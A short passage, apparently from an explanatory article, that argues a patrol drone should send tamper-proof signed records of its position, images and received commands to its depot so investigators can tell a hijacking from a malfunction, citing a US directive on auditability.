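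All these answers depend on knowing what happened, and a hijacking can leave the same wreckage as a malfunction. The US directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. For the patrol drone, this should mean sending the depot signed records during the flight of its position, its camera images and every command it receives, so that an intruder who later controls the drone cannot rewrite them. A jammer can interrupt the records, but investigators could at least tell from the gap when the trouble began.
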